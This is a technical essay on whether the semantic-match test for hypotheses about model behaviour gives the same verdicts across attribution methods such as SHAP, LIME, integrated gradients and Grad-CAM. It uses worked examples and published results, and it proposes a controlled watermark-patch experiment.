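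A user can run the semantic-match procedure with almost any attribution method. But a hypothesis written for SHAP often means something else when applied to another method's attributions, so the user may learn nothing about the model if it fails. Even if the user translates the hypothesis well, the verdict is correct only if the attributions are faithful to the model. Cinà and colleagues state this assumption, and the only evidence that the verdicts are correct comes from experiments with SHAP.

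### Different verdicts on Example A

Example A is a simplified form of the experiment on the synthetic table. The function is g(u, s) = 2us − u, which outputs −u when the switch s is off (s = 0) and u when it is on (s = 1). The hypothesis is that a low u raises the output when the switch is off, so the attribution of u is positive if u is negative and s is 0. This is true of g by construction, so a working test should confirm it.

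This hypothesis alone cannot show that a model has learned the interaction. A model that returned −u and ignored the switch would also pass, since SHAP would give u an attribution of +1 at u = −1. That model would fail a second hypothesis, which is that the attribution of u is negative when u is negative and s is 1. The table shows the results for both hypotheses on the same function at u = −1, with the same LIME settings as in earlier sections.

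| Method | Switch off | Positive? | Switch on | Negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | ½ | yes | −½ | yes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | yes | 0 | no |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 0 | no | −1 | yes |
| Expected gradients | ½ | yes | −½ | yes |
| LIME, on-off version | ⅔ | yes | −⅔ | yes |
| LIME, slope version | −0.6 | no | 0.6 | no |
| Gradient | −1 | no | 1 | no |

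With either baseline, integrated gradients passes one hypothesis and fails the other, because u gets all the credit when the switch has its baseline value and none otherwise. It would pass both with a baseline of s = ½, but the switch is never half on. Averaging over the two baselines, as expected gradients does, also gives the right signs and uses only switch positions that occur.

Both hypotheses fail with the gradient and with the slope version of LIME, although these methods describe the function correctly. With the switch off, the output does fall as u rises. A user who took these failures as evidence about the model would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the interaction backwards. The two versions of LIME also contradict each other, so a report that a hypothesis "failed with LIME" is uninformative unless it gives the settings.

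Neither semantic-match score works well for this example. With the gradient, no case meets the hypothesis, so there is no reference case from which to compute either score. With SHAP, every case with a negative u and the switch off meets the hypothesis, so there are no failing cases to compare in the match AUC. The proportion of cases with the expected sign, which is ExSum's validity, is 100% for SHAP and 0% for the gradient.

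### From slopes to contributions

Multiplying a slope by the feature's distance from its average, as the SHAP formula for linear models does, often restores the sign. In Example A that distance is −1, so the gradient becomes 1 with the switch off and −1 with it on, and LIME's slopes become 0.6 and −0.6. Both methods now pass both hypotheses. If the software reports LIME's slopes per standard deviation, the distance must be in standard deviations too.

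*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) notes that for a linear model this product equals the marginal SHAP value, even when the features depend on each other. The correction can fail for curved models. Suppose a risk score rises steeply with age until 80 and then dips slightly. For an 85-year-old in a population with an average age of 50, the slope is negative and the distance from the average age is positive, so their product is negative. Yet age has raised this person's score far above the average, so its SHAP value is positive.

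The alternative is to keep the slope and rewrite the hypothesis. For Example A, it becomes "the output falls as u rises when the switch is off, and rises with u when the switch is on". The gradient and LIME's slopes pass this version. It arguably describes the interaction better than the original, because it also covers positive values of u. But it doesn't answer whether this person's low u raised their score compared with the average, which is the question SHAP addresses. The user has to decide which of the two questions matters before choosing a method.

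Whether a hypothesis about shares is true can also depend on the attribution method. In Example B, feature b gets 50% of the total attribution from SHAP, on-off LIME and the gradient, and 67% from integrated gradients. The hypothesis "b receives at least 60%" is therefore true with integrated gradients and false with the other three methods, for the same model and input.

### Obstacles for each method

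Cinà and colleagues' experiment on tabular data cannot be repeated with gradient methods, because it used a random forest, which has no usable gradients. If the software returned zeros, the hypothesis would fail in every case, whatever the forest had learned. A neural network could replace the forest, but a fair comparison would require applying SHAP to that network too.

The image and text networks have usable gradients. For text, Aghababaei and colleagues describe discretized integrated gradients, a variant that follows a nonlinear path because points on the straight line may not be representative of text. Researchers would have to choose one of the two paths before testing a hypothesis.

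SHAP values and LIME's slopes have different units, so users cannot apply distance cutoffs chosen for one to the other. Cinà and colleagues considered a median distance of 0.09 low for SHAP, but the same number does not indicate a low distance for LIME's slopes. The match AUC is easier to transfer because it depends only on the order of the distances, so multiplying all attributions by the same positive number does not change it.

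Patel compared SHAP with LIME by dividing each attribution by the sum of the absolute values, which puts methods on a common scale. But the resulting shares are not shares of a prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so a region with 80% of their signed total accounts for 80% of the change from the baseline prediction. With LIME, the same figure is only 80% of the sum of the coefficients. Once a user takes absolute values, the shares from SHAP and integrated gradients no longer measure the change in prediction either.

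Sparse explanations can make shares vary widely between runs. Suppose an image has 50 segments with equal effects. Ten of them are on the object, so its share should be 20%. If LIME keeps only five segments and small sampling errors decide which, the object gets a share of 0% in about 31% of runs and 40% or more in about 26%. The hypothesis "at least 20%" would often fail even though it is true. Removing the limit on the number of features avoids this. Kernel SHAP can have the same problem, because the shap package's default setting selects features and can return exact zeros. Patel switched this selection off.

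Image segments may also cross the edge of a labelled object. Suppose one segment with an attribution of 3 lies inside the object, another with an attribution of 6 lies half inside it, and the segments outside it total 3. The object's share of the total attribution is 75% if the divided segment counts as part of the object, 50% if the user splits it by area, and 25% if it counts as background. Making the object its own segment solves this for LIME and for SHAP with grouped features, but it can change the attributions.

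Grad-CAM has a related problem that the user cannot fix by redrawing segments. Standard ResNets, a family of image networks, reduce a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid before Grad-CAM is applied, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. In one of the X-ray datasets used by Cedro and Chlebus, the marked disease area averages only 709 pixels. Whether a hypothesis about the share of attribution inside such an area holds would depend mostly on how the software enlarges the grid.

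Random variation between runs matters most for hypotheses about signs. Suppose a feature's true attribution is 0.02 in every case, and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.05. About 34% of the estimates will be negative, so the hypothesis that the attribution is positive will appear to hold in only 66% of cases, even though it is always true. For shares in small tables, the problem is usually minor. In Patel's experiment, rerunning Kernel SHAP changed age's share of the total by a median of 0.09 percentage points, and rerunning LIME changed it by 0.44 points. Both changes are small compared with a 10% cutoff, but Patel's model had only 12 features, and LIME varies more when an image has many segments.

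Integrated gradients usually gives identical results when rerun with the same baseline and number of steps, so agreement between runs does not rule out numerical error. Changing the number of steps can reveal this error.

### A fairness test with LIME in place of SHAP

The closest thing to a test of semantic match with another method comes from fairness research. Mougan and colleagues ask whether a model treats two social groups alike. They compute SHAP values for many people and train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these values. If the inspector's AUC is 0.5, it cannot tell the groups apart. A higher AUC means the SHAP values differ between the groups, even if the model's predictions do not. Like semantic match, the test checks for a pattern in attributions across many inputs.

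They then repeated the test with LIME on synthetic data in two scenarios. The data contained features related to group membership in both, but the model relied on them in only one. LIME gave similar results to SHAP in both scenarios, but its results were less stable and it took considerably longer than Tree SHAP. The same comparison appears in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reprints the study, so neither is an independent replication.

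This result is encouraging, but the inspector is much less sensitive than semantic match to the sign and scale of attributions. It learns from data how to use them, so reversing the sign of a feature's attributions or multiplying them by ten loses no information. Semantic match fixes the expected sign or cutoff in advance. The inspector could therefore do equally well with SHAP values and with slopes in a case like Example A, where the two lead to opposite conclusions about a hypothesis.

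LIME and SHAP would not always agree even with an inspector. For a linear model, the slope version of LIME gives every input the same coefficients, apart from noise, so the inspector's AUC stays near 0.5. SHAP values also depend on how far each person's features are from the average. If income raises a credit score and one group has higher incomes, the SHAP values differ between the groups, and the inspector can detect the difference. The similar results on one synthetic dataset do not show that LIME can generally replace SHAP.

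### How much attribution falls on objects

Cedro and Chlebus measured where attributions fall in images with labelled regions. For a region of K pixels, they took the K highest-ranked pixels in the image and calculated the percentage of them inside the region. A random ranking would score, on average, the percentage of the image that the region covers. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a small image network they trained separately on each dataset. The labelled regions are infected lung areas, cats and dogs, and areas of collapsed lung.

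| Method | COVID-19 X-rays | Cats and dogs | Collapsed-lung X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | 34.5% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 25.8% | 36.8% | 1.4% |
| Gradient | 28.3% | 33.7% | 2.4% |
| GradientSHAP | 22.8% | 34.5% | 2.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 22.8% | 34.7% | 2.9% |
| **Region's average share of the image** | **18.1%** | **29.7%** | **1.4%** |

The methods disagree enough to change whether a hypothesis with a cutoff holds. On the COVID-19 images, the hypothesis "at least 30% of the top pixels lie in the infected area" is true on average with feature permutation and false with the other four methods. Feature permutation scores highest on the COVID-19 images but lowest on the other two datasets, so raising or lowering every cutoff by a fixed amount cannot correct for the choice of method.

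Most scores are only a little above the region's share of the image. For cats and dogs, integrated gradients put 34.7% of the top pixels on the animal, compared with about 30% for a random ranking. A hypothesis about such percentages would mainly separate images with large animals from images with small ones. The signs of the attributions were even less informative, because integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and the gradient divided positive attribution between region and background in almost the same proportions as negative attribution.

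*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares several methods on the same images and finds that they differ more on one measure than on another. On a score for how much attribution lies on the object, the gradient got 0.481, integrated gradients 0.510, SmoothGrad 0.549 and LIME 0.553. On the pointing game, which usually measures how often the highest-ranked point lies on the object, the gradient got 0.556 and LIME 0.926. Conclusions about how far the methods agree could therefore depend on whether a hypothesis concerns the share of attribution on the object or the most important point.

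LIME scored well for location but was worst on one of the paper's faithfulness scores, at 6.37, where lower is better and SmoothGrad was best at 6.05. Good location scores therefore don't show that a method is faithful. A network may also use the background, in which case a faithful attribution should fall partly outside the object. Choosing the attribution method that best supports a hypothesis would bring back the confirmation bias that semantic match is meant to prevent.

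### Methods that favour parts of a text

The first-sentence test on SQuAD could give misleading results if an attribution method tends to favour certain positions in a text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six methods for this tendency. They trained language models on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no position carried any information about the label. They trained each model ten times and recorded where each method placed its highest attribution.

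No method spread attribution evenly over the positions. On a scale from 0 (even) to 1, the deviation for BERT on sequences of commas and full stops was 0.53 for the plain gradient, 0.26 for Partition SHAP, 0.23 for LIME and 0.11 for integrated gradients. For ModernBERT, a newer model, the gradient's deviation was 0.66, with a strong bias towards the start of the text.

These deviations may come from the network rather than from errors in the attribution methods. A network trained on random labels may still give more weight to some positions, and a faithful method should show this. Kamp and colleagues argue that at least some of the bias comes from the methods, because they disagree about the same network. But a slope and a SHAP value can differ even when both are correct. Two standard faithfulness measures could not settle the question because they were close to zero for every method.

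In a second experiment, on real text, Kamp and colleagues combined three sentences that each described a cause and its effect, or three that did not, and put them in all six possible orders. Even if one sentence contains the strongest clue, it appears equally often in each position, so an unbiased explanation should favour no position on average. For BERT, the highest attribution fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT on causal texts, Partition SHAP deviated from an even distribution by 0.11 and LIME by only 0.01.

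Cinà and colleagues used the same version of BERT for question answering. A preference for late sentences would have lowered the first sentence's share in both of their models, so it probably does not explain the higher share in the biased one. A user with only one model cannot make this comparison. With ModernBERT and the plain gradient, a preference for the start of the text could make an unbiased model look biased. Changing the order of the sentences, as Kamp and colleagues did, would reveal such a preference, because a high share that stays with the first position cannot come from the content of one sentence. It could still come from either the model or the method, so a comparison with an unbiased model is still needed.

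### An experiment to settle the question

The easiest next step would be to rerun the SQuAD experiment with LIME and integrated gradients, because its two models have a known difference. Cinà and colleagues took about an hour to fine-tune the two models and two days to compute SHAP values for the validation set, so computing time is not a serious obstacle.

A stricter experiment would use images and establish each network's behaviour without relying on attributions. It could adapt the watermark study by Clark and colleagues, who found that heatmaps highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. Researchers would add a small coloured patch at a random position to photographs of cats and dogs, then train ten pairs of networks. In each pair, they would train the biased network on photographs in which 90% of dogs and 10% of cats have the patch, and the unbiased network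 on photographs in which half of each have it.

For each test photograph with a patch, the researchers would restore the original pixels and run the network again. If this lowered the score for "dog" by at least 0.1, they would count the case as reliant on the patch. Before computing any attributions, they would check that reliant cases are common in the biased networks and rare in the unbiased ones. This definition does not use attributions, so a high match AUC could no longer result from arithmetic alone, as it can in the published experiments.

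The hypothesis is that the patch raised the score for "dog". To give it the same meaning for every method, all of them should compare the photograph with the same baseline, such as a blurred copy of the original without the patch. They should also use the same segments, with the patch as one of them. The patch's contribution would then be:

| Method | Contribution of the patch |
|---|---|
| SHAP | SHAP value of the patch's segment |
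| LIME | on-off coefficient of the segment, with no limit on the number of features |
| Integrated gradients | sum of the attributions of the patch's pixels |
| Gradient | sum over the patch's pixels of slope times difference from the baseline |

Dividing each contribution by the total absolute contribution of all segments puts the methods on the same scale. The researchers would explain the predictions of both networks in a pair for every test photograph and pool the results. They would then compute the match AUC for reliant against non-reliant cases, averaged over many reliant reference cases. They would run SHAP and LIME with ten random seeds each, and integrated gradients with 50, 300 and 1,000 steps. They would also test a second baseline, such as plain grey, to see how much the verdicts depend on the baseline.

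Two controls would show whether a good score comes from what the networks learned. In the first, the researchers would replace the networks' weights with random numbers and recompute the attributions, while keeping the original division into reliant and non-reliant cases. In the second, they would vary the patch size and give each segment an attribution equal to its area. Both controls should score about 0.5. A method that responded only to the image would also score about 0.5, because both networks see the same photographs and would therefore get the same attributions.

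The researchers should publish the criterion for success before they compute any attributions. A reasonable criterion would be a match AUC of at least 0.8 in nine of the ten pairs, with both controls below 0.6. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but setting them in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit a favoured method.

A simpler score would count verdicts on whole networks. The researchers would set a rule using separate networks, then apply it to label each of the 20 networks as biased or unbiased from its attributions alone. A confusion matrix, which counts correct and incorrect verdicts of each kind, would show whether a method misses biases or reports ones that do not exist. Tossing a coin for each network would correctly label at least nine of the ten biased networks and at least nine of the ten unbiased ones only about once in 8,700 attempts. *A Confusion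 Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar matrix to measure the faithfulness of attributions.

The pairs should also include weaker biases, such as a patch on 60% or 75% of dogs, because a method that detects only an extreme bias would be little use in an audit. Clark and colleagues' findings give some reason to expect integrated gradients to perform poorly even on the strong bias. But the researchers measured average importance over the watermarked area without separating evidence for a class from evidence against it, so a signed hypothesis with a well-chosen baseline might work better.
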